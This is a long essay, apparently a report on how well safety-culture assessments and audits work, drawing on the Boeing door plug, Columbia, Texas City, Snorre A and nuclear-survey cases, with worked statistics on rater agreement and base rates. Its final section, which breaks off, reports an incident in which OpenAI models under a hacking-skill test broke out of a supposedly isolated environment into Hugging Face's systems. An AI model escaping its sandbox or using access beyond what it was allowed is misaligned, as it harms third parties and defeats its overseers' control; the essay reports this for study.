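Investigators also had difficulty with the third step, because they could not ask an unknown person why he did something. They looked instead at what anyone in his position would have faced. The instruction on removals was over 50 pages long and listed more cases where staff did not need a record than cases where they did. The one member of the door team who regularly opened plugs, a man with about 25 years' experience, was on leave on both days. The four colleagues whom the NTSB interviewed had each worked on these doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. The factory had recorded the job on only six airplanes since the start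 of 2022, while building at least 30 a month, so they had had few chances to learn.

The NTSB concluded that these conditions made the mistake more likely, but it could not explain why the person made it. The investigators said they could not tell whether he understood how important the record was. The instruction may have confused him, or he may have known the rule and ignored it because the airplane was late.

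The evidence from other decisions is much stronger. Between 2013 and 2023, Boeing substantially revised the removal instruction 11 times. From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing. Internal audits on several production lines kept finding unauthorised removals, and from 2020 to 2023 Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about the process. The NTSB supports its case with the accident triangle, the rule of thumb that Reiman and Oedewald reject. The earlier lapses are good evidence without it, because they were failures of the same process that failed in September 2023.

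The investigators' findings fit well under control, understanding and awareness, although the investigators did not sort them that way. The weakness in control was that Boeing relied on the removal record to see that a part was no longer in its approved state, and whoever disturbed the part had to remember to create that record. If that person forgot, the inspection was missed too.

The failure of awareness was less obvious, because Boeing had noticed the problem. It kept correcting the instruction without checking whether the corrections worked. It also did not assess the risk of a large change in its workforce. A Boeing vice president estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25% or 30% in a decade. By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing began a formal risk study of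 removals that June, but had not finished it when the plug blew out.

There was also some evidence of poor understanding. The NTSB asked 15 production staff and contractors what a safety management system was, and none could explain it. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work.

The NTSB did not reach a conclusion about Boeing's safety culture because it had interviewed too few people, and they disagreed about whether they could raise concerns safely. The investigators had planned a survey for October 2024, but Boeing's machinists went on strike for seven weeks. The NTSB then dropped the survey because the answers would no longer show what the factory had been like in September 2023. Instead, it recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the culture. That was the right decision, although it left unanswered the question many people cared about most.

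The NTSB also recommended that Boeing clarify the instruction, train staff in a structured way for unusual jobs and check whether its corrections work. It asked the FAA to improve its records so that inspectors can spot recurring problems. Over the previous year, FAA inspectors had listed 68 alleged breaches at Renton without citing the removal instruction. The NTSB also urged Boeing to complete a new design in which extra devices hold the plug even without bolts, and staff cannot fit the wall panels until those devices are engaged. The new design is probably the most dependable remedy because it works even when everyone forgets the form, but it protects only this part of the airplane.

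### Foam strikes and unanswered requests

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The physical cause was damage during launch. According to a NASA teaching case (NASA, 2011), a piece of insulating foam about two feet long came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds into the flight and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. According to the Columbia board, the impact opened a breach in the heat protection on the wing's leading edge.

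NASA knew about the strike almost at once. Specialists who had examined the launch film emailed a report and video clips to people across the agency and its contractors. The Columbia board counted three requests by NASA engineers or managers for pictures of the wing in orbit. The first went to Wayne Hale, a manager who had a Top Secret clearance and knew from his years in mission control how to ask the military for such pictures. He agreed to look into it, but NASA never obtained them.

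The managers' calm made more sense in the light of earlier flights, because debris had hit shuttles many times and they had landed safely. Diane Vaughan had already described this process in her study of Challenger's seals. Le Coze (2006), in *Safety and security in the light of complexity*, summarises her account in five stages:

1. A sign of a possible problem appears.
2. People treat it as a serious danger, because the part is not behaving as it should.
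3. They investigate.
4. They come to regard the behaviour as normal and revise the standard to include it.
5. They judge the risk acceptable under the new standard.

Nobody in this sequence has to be careless, but the standard by which people judge the next strike now includes the previous ones.

The Columbia board found that NASA had tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification, and that the programme's safety staff had stayed silent when they should have acted as a check. To test whether this was an isolated lapse, the board compared the discussions of the foam with those on the eve of Challenger's launch 17 years earlier. It concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the earlier institutional failure.

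The evidence about awareness is mixed. Individual engineers were alert to the danger, but no one with authority was required to investigate their concerns. Control had weakened because NASA raised the limit on acceptable foam damage whenever the damage exceeded it. NASA also understood the risk less well than it believed, because it relied on a run of safe landings instead of knowledge of what a large piece of foam could do to the wing. To address these weaknesses, the board recommended that an independent engineering authority be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any exceptions, and that every shuttle be routinely photographed in orbit.

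The Columbia board also went much further than the NTSB later did with Boeing. According to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*, the board found that NASA's management system was unsafe for running the shuttle beyond the short term and that the agency lacked a strong safety culture. It was convinced that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

The claim that organisational causes and the foam contributed equally is hard to test, because there is no common measure for comparing the effect of a budget with that of a foam strike. The board had also thought the accident was unlikely to be a random event, and members of Congress had encouraged it to examine the whole human spaceflight programme. Investigators who look for organisational causes usually find some. The narrower finding, that NASA repeatedly accepted foam strikes without good technical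 reasons, has firmer support and is enough to justify the recommendations.

Le Coze describes a second pattern, which Scott Snook calls practical drift. Managers write closely coordinated procedures for the worst case, and each group then quietly adapts its own part to everyday work. This does no harm until several adaptations coincide. The door plug accident fits this pattern better than it fits Vaughan's. The rivet mechanics, the interior fitters and the inspector each did a limited job, and none of them was responsible for noticing that the others had assumed too much. But an investigator with two patterns to choose from can make one of them fit most accidents, so a good fit is weak evidence.

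### Low injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of all its American refineries. BP appointed a panel of 11, chaired by the former Secretary of State James Baker. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) is usually called the Baker report.

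The panel began in effect at the fourth step, by asking whether the weaknesses that people suspected at Texas City also existed elsewhere in the company. It did not investigate the explosion itself, since its terms of reference ruled out looking for the root cause or apportioning blame, which other investigators were doing. Its members visited all five refineries, held public meetings nearby and interviewed staff from the refineries to head office. They also surveyed the workforce, read company documents and sent technical consultants to review the plants. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt acknowledged that BP paid for all this and praised the panel's independence.

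The panel's best-known finding is that BP took its greatly reduced injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. The injury rate mainly reflected personal safety, which is the prevention of slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time.

Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year, nearly all from falls and vehicles, and better boots and lower speed limits reduce them to five. The injury rate has fallen by 75%, but a corroding pipe is just as likely to burst as before. Managers who see only the injury rate will think the whole refinery has become safer. The Baker panel concluded that reliance on injury rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had given BP false confidence. This failure of understanding then damaged awareness, because managers who think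 they already have a good measure of danger have little reason to look for another.

The panel also found weaknesses in control. BP had its own standards for inspecting equipment and testing critical alarms, but no system to ensure that refineries met them on time. Head office gave plant managers a lot of freedom without telling them clearly what it expected on process safety. It also overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and some operators and maintenance workers were doing a lot of overtime. The panel's other findings are more believable because it said it lacked the information to decide the most damaging question, whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety.

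The Baker panel carried out its assessment in 2006, when everybody at BP knew about the explosion and the company had begun to change. The NTSB abandoned its Boeing survey because of a similar problem. The delay mattered less to the Baker panel, whose main task was to judge how well the refineries would be run in future, but it makes the panel's findings less reliable as a description of Texas City on the morning of the explosion.

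The Independent reported that BP accepted all ten recommendations, which included visible leadership on process safety, a new system for managing its risks, public reporting of results and an independent monitor for five years. The monitor was particularly important because BP had shown that it could sincerely misjudge its own progress.

### The same questions before and after an accident

Investigators at Boeing, NASA and BP asked much the same questions as the team at the Nordic plant. Rasmussen and Svedung proposed a single tool for both kinds of work. The tool centres on an AcciMap, a chart that connects the physical events in an accident with the decisions that made them possible, from those of the driver or operator up to those of the government.

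One example is the transport of dangerous goods by road. Suppose a tanker slides off an icy road. The investigator opens a screen that shows the main things an accident might depend on, such as the road, the truck, the driver, the load and the schedule. She selects the road and answers a series of questions. If the road was properly maintained, that line of questions ends. If nobody had cleared the ice, the tool tells her to ask the local road authority whether it was short of staff or money, or preoccupied with something else.

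The investigator then fills in a questionnaire for each decision that contributed. It covers the same needs of decision makers as Rasmussen and Svedung's criteria, as well as whether the task was unusual and whether there was pressure from time, cost or workload. She can look up similar cases in a database to see what other investigators asked.

An auditor can use the same screens when there has been no tanker crash. She picks a function, such as scheduling, and compares what managers tell the planners to achieve with what the planners report back about actual conditions. She records any mismatch as a finding. If the company requires drivers to rest but receives reports only on late deliveries, it cannot know whether the drivers are resting.

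Rasmussen and Svedung built a prototype for reporting accidents from the scene, but they only sketched the part for auditing an organisation. The idea is still sound, since it makes an investigator ask about the road authority's budget before she blames the driver, and lets an auditor learn from earlier crashes. However, they drew the general chart from past accidents, so it will be least helpful with a new kind of accident.

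Unlike an investigator, an auditor also has no accident to show her which of many decisions to examine. An auditor at Renton in August 2023 could have found the unwieldy instruction, the repeated breaches and the inexperienced workforce, and those findings would have justified action. But she could not have known that the trouble would come from a door plug, and she would have found many other problems that never led to anything.

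### The objection from hindsight

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In the NTSB press release *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the agency's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". They are easier to see now than in 2023, when they were among many other reports, audits and alerts, most of which concerned things that did not end in an accident.

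Even an investigator without this bias has a problem, because she studies only organisations that have had accidents. Suppose that 1 factory in 1,000 will have a serious accident next year, and that this factory has a long, confusing instruction that staff often ignore. If half of the other 999 have one too, a factory with such an instruction has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being the one that will have the accident. If just 1% of the others have one, the chance is about 1 in 11, and the instruction is an excellent warning sign. An investigator who visits only the factory that had the accident cannot tell how common such instructions are elsewhere, so she cannot tell how well they predict accidents.

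Investigators also look mainly for faults. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the Columbia board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that a report on the good things NASA does would be thicker than his inch-thick one. The Baker panel likewise chose to focus on deficiencies it thought BP could correct, but said it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP.

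This objection is serious, but it applies to some findings more than others. A condition can help cause an accident even if it is common elsewhere. Ice may explain why a tanker left the road, even though most drivers on icy roads get home. Similarly, the NTSB's finding that the missing record led to a missing inspection does not depend on how other factories behave. The objection is much stronger against claims that an organisation was unusually bad, or that a competent assessor would have predicted the accident, because those claims require a comparison with other organisations.

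### What investigators can do about it

The simplest remedy is to rely on evidence that people created before they knew the outcome. The three requests for images of Columbia's wing are strong evidence because engineers made them while the shuttle was still in orbit. The Columbia board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, but these are weaker evidence because the board identified them afterwards, when it knew what the images would have shown. In the Boeing case, the log entry of 17 September shows that someone knew a removal record was needed before anyone opened the plug. Dated evidence prevents investigators from crediting people with knowledge they did not have, but it does not show how often people raised similar worries and no accident followed.

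Comparing sister sites can help investigators judge whether a weakness explains an accident. The Baker panel found a very positive, open and trusting environment at Cherry Point and a generally positive one at Carson, but found that BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Toledo and Whiting had much the same weakness as Texas City but no disaster on the same scale, so poor trust alone was not enough to cause one. The panel also found that staff at all five refineries had tolerated serious departures from safe practice. That shared problem is a good reason to direct recommendations at the whole company, but it does not explain why the explosion happened at Texas City rather than Cherry Point.

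Five sites are too few to show much more. If the panel had chosen three refineries at random as the weak ones, Texas City would have been among them 60% of the time. The assessors also knew which refinery had exploded, which may have influenced what they noticed there. Because the same head office ran all five, comparing them could not show whether BP was worse than its competitors. The panel held a few meetings with other companies about how they managed process safety. These were useful for finding better practices, but they were no substitute for inspecting those companies' refineries as thoroughly as BP's.

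Investigators can also examine decisions that turned out well. Boeing's records showed 62 earlier occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed a door plug, and NTSB investigators noted that each had the correct paperwork. These records cannot show how often staff skipped the process, because a search for paperwork would miss any plug opened without it. The 62 cases show that some people could follow the instruction despite its length, which suggests that inexperience may have mattered more than the instruction alone.

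The Columbia board's comparison with Challenger has a different limitation. Because both flights ended in disaster, it shows that NASA repeated a pattern, but not how often that pattern preceded a safe landing. Investigators could learn more from flights on which an engineer raised a similar worry and managers either delayed the launch or went ahead without harm. The board's criticism would be stronger if managers had usually demanded proof of danger before acting, but if they had usually investigated promptly, the handling of Columbia would look more like an exception.

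Agreement between investigations is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Columbia and Baker reports both describe organisations that mistook past success for safety. But two members of the Baker panel, the engineer Nancy Leveson and the psychologist Douglas Wiegmann, had already worked on the Columbia investigation, Leveson as a consultant to its board. Both were well qualified, but two reports that draw on some of the same experts are not fully independent evidence for a theory those experts share.

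The best way to test a finding about a whole organisation is to check a random sample of its ordinary work. When the NTSB examined the few work plans for the area around the door plug, it found that staff had installed insulation out of sequence and had marked unfinished work incorrectly. It worried that these errors were signs of wider problems in the factory. Investigators could test this by picking 50 airplanes at random from the same months and checking the same plans. If 40 had similar errors, the problem would be how the factory normally worked, and it would have been bad luck that this particular airplane had the accident. If only two did, investigators should ask what was different about the accident airplane.

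## How accurate and repeatable these judgements are

Managers at the Nordic plant used ratings from three psychologists to plan changes. Before relying on those ratings, they could have asked whether another team would have given the same ones, and whether plants with good ratings turn out to be safer.

A judgement can be repeatable without being accurate. Two teams who had never heard of dust explosions would probably agree, wrongly, that a flour mill's operators understand its hazards very well. Disagreement is still a bad sign, because when two teams give opposite verdicts on the same plant, at least one is mistaken.

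### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two teams visit the same ten plants and rate each of the six VTT criteria as good or poor, giving 60 pairs of ratings. The teams agree on 48 of them, or 80%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each team rates 75% of the criteria good. If they assigned those ratings at random, both would say "good" 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both would say "poor" 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), for a total of 62.5% agreement.

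Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement the teams achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The teams' agreement was a little less than halfway from 0 to 1.

| | Second team: good | Second team: poor |
|---|---|---|
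| First team: good | 39 | 6 |
| First team: poor | 6 | 9 |

Each team found 15 poor results, but only nine were the same. A regulator who had hired only the first team would have demanded six improvements that the second team would have called unnecessary, and missed six others that the second team would have asked for.

Kappa matters most when nearly all the ratings are good. If each team had rated 90% of the 60 criteria good and they had still agreed on 48, they would have agreed on no poor ratings. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa would be about −0.11. Reporting only "80% agreement" could therefore hide complete disagreement about where the problems are.

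### Whether assessors agree in practice

Direct evidence is scarce. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, note that there has been comparatively little research on how well safety audits perform, although organisations rely on them. The Nordic team reported "very similar results" but gave no kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between raters. The ASSURANCE teams differed widely on the probability of accidents at one ammonia store, so we can't assume that qualified people will agree.

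Some evidence suggests why assessors might differ. Svensson (2010), in *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*, interviewed 13 inspectors at a European civil aviation authority. They thought safety culture was vital to safe operations but had no standard way of assessing it. They used the idea to explore how an airline's informal habits matched its formal rules. A good inspector may learn a lot this way. But Svensson did not ask the inspectors to assess the same airline, so the study cannot show how often their verdicts would differ.

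Verdicts can also differ because teams talk to different people. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites. Its figures imply that differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers, and differences among people at the same site accounted for the rest.

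Averaging over many people removes much of this noise. The researchers had about 46 usable replies per site. If they had repeated the survey with 46 other people at each site, the two sets of site averages would have had a correlation of about 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. With only 12 people per site, the correlation would have been about 0.4. This figure doesn't apply directly to the Nordic team's 12 interviews, because an interview yields more information per person than a questionnaire. Still, two teams that each interviewed a different dozen people could easily get different impressions of the same plant.

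Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017), in *Digging deeper! Insights from a multi-method assessment of safety culture*, tried to make a deeper kind of assessment repeatable. At a German nuclear plant, they asked 24 middle managers how far staff followed each of 64 work practices. They then looked for gaps between what people did and what they said they valued, and inferred from them what people took for granted. The researchers repeated the procedure at a second plant and reported adequate validity at both, which is good evidence that the method works outside the plant where they developed it. They did not test whether two teams assessing the same plant would agree.

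### The survey before the Snorre A blowout

On 28 November 2004, Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform off Norway. According to Equinor Industriminne, a history of the company, the well had a hole in its casing, and Statoil had shut it down in December 2003. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Helicopters took most people to nearby platforms, and about 35 stayed behind. They broke several safety rules to restore the main power, then pumped drilling mud into the well until they stopped the flow.

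Staff on Snorre A answered a safety culture survey in 2003, before a blowout there. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), the survey failed to detect safety problems that became clear after the accident.

Statoil (now Equinor) published its own list of causes, admitting that the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions (Equinor, 2005). It also reported that staff did not know enough about risky operations, and that responsibilities were unclear because people had not properly understood recent reorganisations. Questionnaires tend to miss such weaknesses because staff can't report problems they aren't aware of.

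But the comparison doesn't prove that the survey was wrong when staff answered it. At least 11 months passed between the survey and the blowout, and Statoil had taken over the field only in January 2003, so the organisation may have got worse in that time. The investigators also knew about the blowout when they made their judgement. Strauch (2015) questions whether accident investigators can or should examine safety culture at all. If that doubt is justified, their findings are a doubtful standard for judging a survey. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with rescuing the situation, so staff who gave themselves high marks may have been right about how they would handle an emergency but wrong about how well they planned the work.

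A Dutch case avoids the problem of delay. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a survey of a military helicopter squadron in September 2013. For each of 28 items, staff chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace, from a "pathological" culture to a "generative" one, the most mature. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The co-pilot had seen the post but decided not to mention it. The captain had also seen it and changed course without discussing it with the crew.

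The researchers could compare the survey with the accident report on seven topics. On six of them, including openness and learning from past accidents, staff had described a more mature culture than the report did. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey, if it predicted anything, predicted the opposite of its findings, and they think Antonsen found the same on Snorre A.

This case can't show that good scores predict accidents, because it covers only one squadron, where 31 of 76 staff replied, and one crew on one flight. Researchers would need to compare many squadrons and find more accidents among those with higher scores. They also decided for themselves which level of maturity each finding represented, and some of their choices are odd, such as classing a co-pilot's irritation with a ground marshaller as "pathological". The case does support the weaker conclusion that people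 who describe their workplace as open may still keep quiet when it matters.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Morrow and colleagues provide much better evidence, because their sample covered 97% of American nuclear plant sites, whether or not anything had gone wrong there. In summer 2010 they invited 6,333 people to fill in a questionnaire, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The final questionnaire had 60 statements on nine subjects, such as managers' commitment to safety and willingness to raise concerns. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

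The table shows eight of these comparisons. A negative figure means that sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a result that Morrow and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
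| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven in the next. If it were unrelated to performance, chance would produce about one significant result among these 22 correlations, so staff opinion does contain some information about how well a plant runs. The correlations are also similar in size to those between safety culture and accidents or injuries in earlier reviews of other industries, which ranged from −0.22 to −0.39.

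These relationships are weak for judging a single plant. The correlation of −0.27 for emergency shutdowns in 2011 means the survey accounts for about 7% of the variation in shutdowns between sites. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 59% of sites with below-average scores would have more shutdowns than average in the following year, compared with 50% if scores and shutdowns were unrelated. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.02 to −0.49.

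It's also unclear whether the low opinions or the shutdowns came first. Staff who had been through several shutdowns in early 2010 may have thought less of the plant because of them. Such a plant would probably have trouble in 2011 as well, and the regulator could have predicted that from the shutdowns without a survey. To test whether the survey adds anything, the researchers would have to compare sites with similar records in 2010, which they did not do. They say that their results cannot establish a cause.

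Together, the nine subjects explained 39% of the variation in the number of concerns that staff took to the regulator in 2011, but no more than 6% of the variation in any of the regulator's other six measures for that year. These figures are adjusted for the number of predictors. Staff took more concerns to the regulator at sites where people saw less of a questioning attitude. This makes sense, since people who can't get an answer from their boss may go to the regulator instead.

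Staff rated their own responsibility for safety at 6.54 out of 7 on average, and that rating had little relation to performance. Questions about colleagues and managers were more informative. The score had no significant relation to injuries at work in either year, which fits the Baker panel's warning that injuries are a poor guide to process safety.

The 11 measures did not include major accidents, because none happened. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe a larger study by Bergman and colleagues that covered more serious incidents. The study linked 7,467 survey replies from 42 sites of a chemical company to over 14,000 incident records from the two years before and the two years after the survey. Staff opinion predicted incidents, but it predicted the most severe ones for the shortest period. A regulator who grants a ten-year licence partly because of good survey results would therefore be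 relying on them long after they were out of date.

Reiman and Rollenhagen argue that nobody should expect a strong correlation between culture and safety, because culture is only one of many things that affect safety. A plant with an excellent culture may still have old pipes. This is a good defence of the idea that culture matters, but it does not help an assessor judge whether a particular plant is safe.

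### When few organisations are weak

Even a much better assessment could label more sound organisations than weak ones as weak if most organisations are sound. Suppose five of 100 organisations are too weak to run a dangerous system, and an assessor correctly identifies 80% of the weak ones and correctly passes 80% of the sound ones. The assessor would label 23 organisations as weak, but 19 of them would be sound.

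| | Flagged as weak | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

She flags 23 organisations, but only four are weak. If a regulator closed all 23, it would close 19 sound organisations and leave one weak organisation running. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common weakness is. The correlation between her verdicts and actual weakness is about 0.31, close to many of the figures from the nuclear survey.

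A flag still raises the chance that an organisation is weak from 5% to about 17%, which is a good reason to look more closely. A second team that was equally good and made independent mistakes would narrow the 23 flagged organisations to about seven, of which three would be weak. The gain would be smaller if the second team used the same criteria and spoke to the same people, because it would repeat many of the first team's mistakes.

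Assessments are more useful where there is already reason to suspect trouble. If 40 of the 100 organisations were weak, the same assessor would flag 44, of which 32 (73%) would be weak. This supports the NRC's practice of sending its assessors to interview staff in depth at plants that already have problems.

A pass raises the probability that an organisation is sound only from 95% to 99%. Of the 77 organisations that passed, 76 are sound, but the assessor would have been right 95% of the time if she had passed every organisation without assessing any of them.

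Accidents won't show how good she is either. Suppose a weak organisation has a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident each year and a sound one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The 100 organisations would then have one accident about every seven years, and about 59% of the accidents would happen at organisations that had passed, because far more organisations passed than were flagged. After 20 years there might be three accidents, two of them at organisations that had passed. The public would reasonably conclude that the assessments were useless, even though a flagged organisation is more than twice as likely to have an accident as one that passed.

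Norway's accident investigators faced the same difficulty. Lofquist recounts that the government asked them to review civil aviation during major changes in the industry. In 2005 they reported that safety was still "high", but warned that the small number of accidents made it hard to measure.

### How audits give false comfort

A good report before a disaster doesn't prove that the audit was bad, because many accidents will follow good reports even when auditors are competent. An audit deserves more criticism if the auditors examined the thing that later failed and found little wrong with it.

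Audits can miss serious safety problems, as happened on Piper Alpha, the oil platform where an explosion and fire killed 167 people in 1988. Workers used written permits to tell each shift which equipment was out of service for repair. The operator's staff monitored and audited the permit system without reporting serious problems, but the public inquiry found that workers had regularly ignored the written procedure. Ten years later, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia killed two people. About six months before the explosion, a team from Esso's parent company had audited Esso's safety management system and reported favourably. The Royal Commission found that Esso had planned a systematic study of the hazards in the part of the plant that exploded, but had never carried it out.

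Hutchinson and colleagues analyse investigators' complaints about audit quality after an accident as counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, better auditing would have prevented the Longford explosion only if the auditors had noticed that the hazard study was missing and reported it as urgent, and Esso had then acted in time. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of happening, a better audit would have had only about a one-in-three chance of preventing the explosion. An investigator who blames the auditors should say which step failed, because a company that ignored its auditors needs a different remedy from one whose auditors missed the problem.

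In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, Le Coze and Dupré describe how industry reviewers gave their top rating to the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which then came within three-eighths of an inch of a loss-of-coolant accident. Le Coze and Dupré offer three possible explanations: the reviewers may have lacked time or not seen that the area was critical, they may have lacked the expertise to challenge the plant's engineers, or they may have had the wrong idea of what makes a plant safe. More days on site would help only if the first explanation is right.

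Le Coze and Dupré also studied audits in ordinary conditions, mainly in the chemical industry. At one international company, teams of two or three auditors usually spent two or three days at a site. The researchers spent several days at one of these sites and found that a new director made decisions differently and that a younger person had replaced the experienced safety manager. The site had also changed how it used contractors and recruited and trained staff, and people sometimes adapted procedures under pressure to produce. None of this was in the audits. The auditors had gone through the safety management system one item at a time and had not asked how the changes affected each other.

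Head office used these audits to rank its sites and decide its safety strategy. Corporate managers thought the audits monitored the sites effectively, but safety staff at the sites doubted their quality. The researchers saw the same omissions as the staff, though some of the staff's doubts may have been self-interested because their sites were being ranked. A ranking based on those audits would have given head office no reason to visit a site that was changing quickly.

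Technical staff complained that auditors spent time on lesser matters, such as whether people used the pedestrian crossings, when they could have been checking a sensor that stops a chemical release. An auditor who doesn't understand the chemistry would understandably prefer to check the crossings. Le Coze and Dupré don't count how often auditors do this, so we can't conclude that most audits are like this.

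### Rehearsed answers and dependent assessors

Many of the people Le Coze and Dupré interviewed called auditing a routine in which staff learn, after a few years, which answers will satisfy the auditors. Auditors also rely heavily on paperwork, such as vessel inspection records or signatures meant to show that somebody consulted an expert, but an expert can sign a plan without reading it.

An announced visit can mislead an assessor even if nobody lies. If the manager of the swimming pool knows that she is coming on Tuesday, he may tidy the chemical store on Monday, move the acid to another room and remind the lifeguards about the incident book. Everything she sees on Tuesday is real, but the acid may be back in the chemical store by Friday.

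Rehearsal also raises kappa, because assessment teams that hear the same prepared answers and read the same tidy records will give matching ratings. A regulator who tests only for agreement could therefore conclude that the method is reliable when the organisation was just well rehearsed. Assessors can make rehearsal harder by choosing a record at random, going to the equipment it describes and asking the person who signed it to show them what was done.

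Many of the people in the study preferred "cross auditing", in which someone who does a similar job elsewhere in the company does the audit. This auditor understands the work and goes straight to the important questions, but also shares the company's assumptions and may be lenient with a colleague who will audit the auditor's own site next year.

Outside assessors can depend on the organisation too, because it often pays them. *Auditing with Accountability*, a report on British financial audits, describes fundamental doubts about whether auditors are willing or able to challenge a company's managers. Financial auditors have a legal duty to say whether the accounts give a true and fair view, whereas an assessor of safety culture may be bound only by a contract.

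A company can get a favourable assessor without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose that five of the ten firms offering assessments would pass the company and the other five would fail it. The company picks a firm at random each year, drops any that fails it and keeps the first that passes it. By the third year, it has a 92% chance of having found a firm that passes it. Each firm has given its honest opinion, but the public eventually sees only a long record of good reports. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the assessor itself or by requiring the company to disclose every assessment it has paid for.

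### Improving an organisation without predicting accidents

People who carry out evaluations often reply that prediction isn't their purpose. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking without knowing whether he would have had a heart attack. Similarly, an assessor who notices the identical drums can get the pool to change supplier, whether or not anyone would have mixed the chemicals. SSM (2009), the Swedish regulator's summary of the Finnish researchers' work, describes regular assessment as a tool that helps an organisation concentrate on what matters most for safety.

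This is a good reply, and it explains why the Nordic plant could benefit from learning that its working practices needed more attention than its attitudes. But an evaluation can only lead to improvement if the organisation can act on it, and sometimes the weakness the assessor found makes that harder.

*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes an assessment of Norway's national rail administration in 2010 and a follow-up in 2011. The administration had put significant effort into its improvements, but they seemed to suffer from the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to correct. Rolfsen advised it to get better at managing change and at understanding the values behind everyday practice before trying anything more specific. This advice is probably right, although following it requires some of the ability to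 manage change that the administration lacked.

Statoil had an even stronger reason to improve after the blowout on Snorre A. The near-disaster and two investigations gave it a far more detailed account of its weaknesses than any survey could, but in May 2010 it had another serious incident, in a well on its Gullfaks C platform. The Norwegian regulator ordered the company to carry out further studies. IRIS (2011), an independent study for Statoil, was meant to explain why measures taken after earlier incidents, including Snorre A, had not had the desired effect on Gullfaks C.

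Anyone who defends evaluations by their benefits should therefore show that organisations improve after being evaluated, and improve more than similar organisations that weren't. There is little evidence of this kind. Reiman and Rollenhagen report that studies of culture change in safety are scarce. The defence also requires some accuracy, because an assessor who can't identify real weaknesses will lead the organisation to spend its money on fixing the wrong things. She doesn't have to predict accidents.

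The reply also gives up the use of evaluations that regulators and the public care about most. If an evaluation is valuable only because it helps an organisation improve, a good overall rating is not a sufficient reason to let the organisation run a reactor. A regulator can rely more on particular findings that she can check. The assessor may be wrong to rate the swimming pool's mindfulness "quite poor", and the pool's accident record may never show whether the rating was right. But anyone can check whether the two drums in the store look the same, and the regulator can keep the pool closed until they look different.

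## Applying the criteria to an AI developer

At an AI developer, dates, permissions and records are the easiest findings to check. An assessor can establish when an employee first saw a problem, who had the authority to stop a training run, and what staff expected a test to show before they ran it.

The main case is an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The test measured hacking skill and ran in an environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. OpenAI's later accounts give dates for much of what its staff saw and decided.

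### How a developer differs from a nuclear plant

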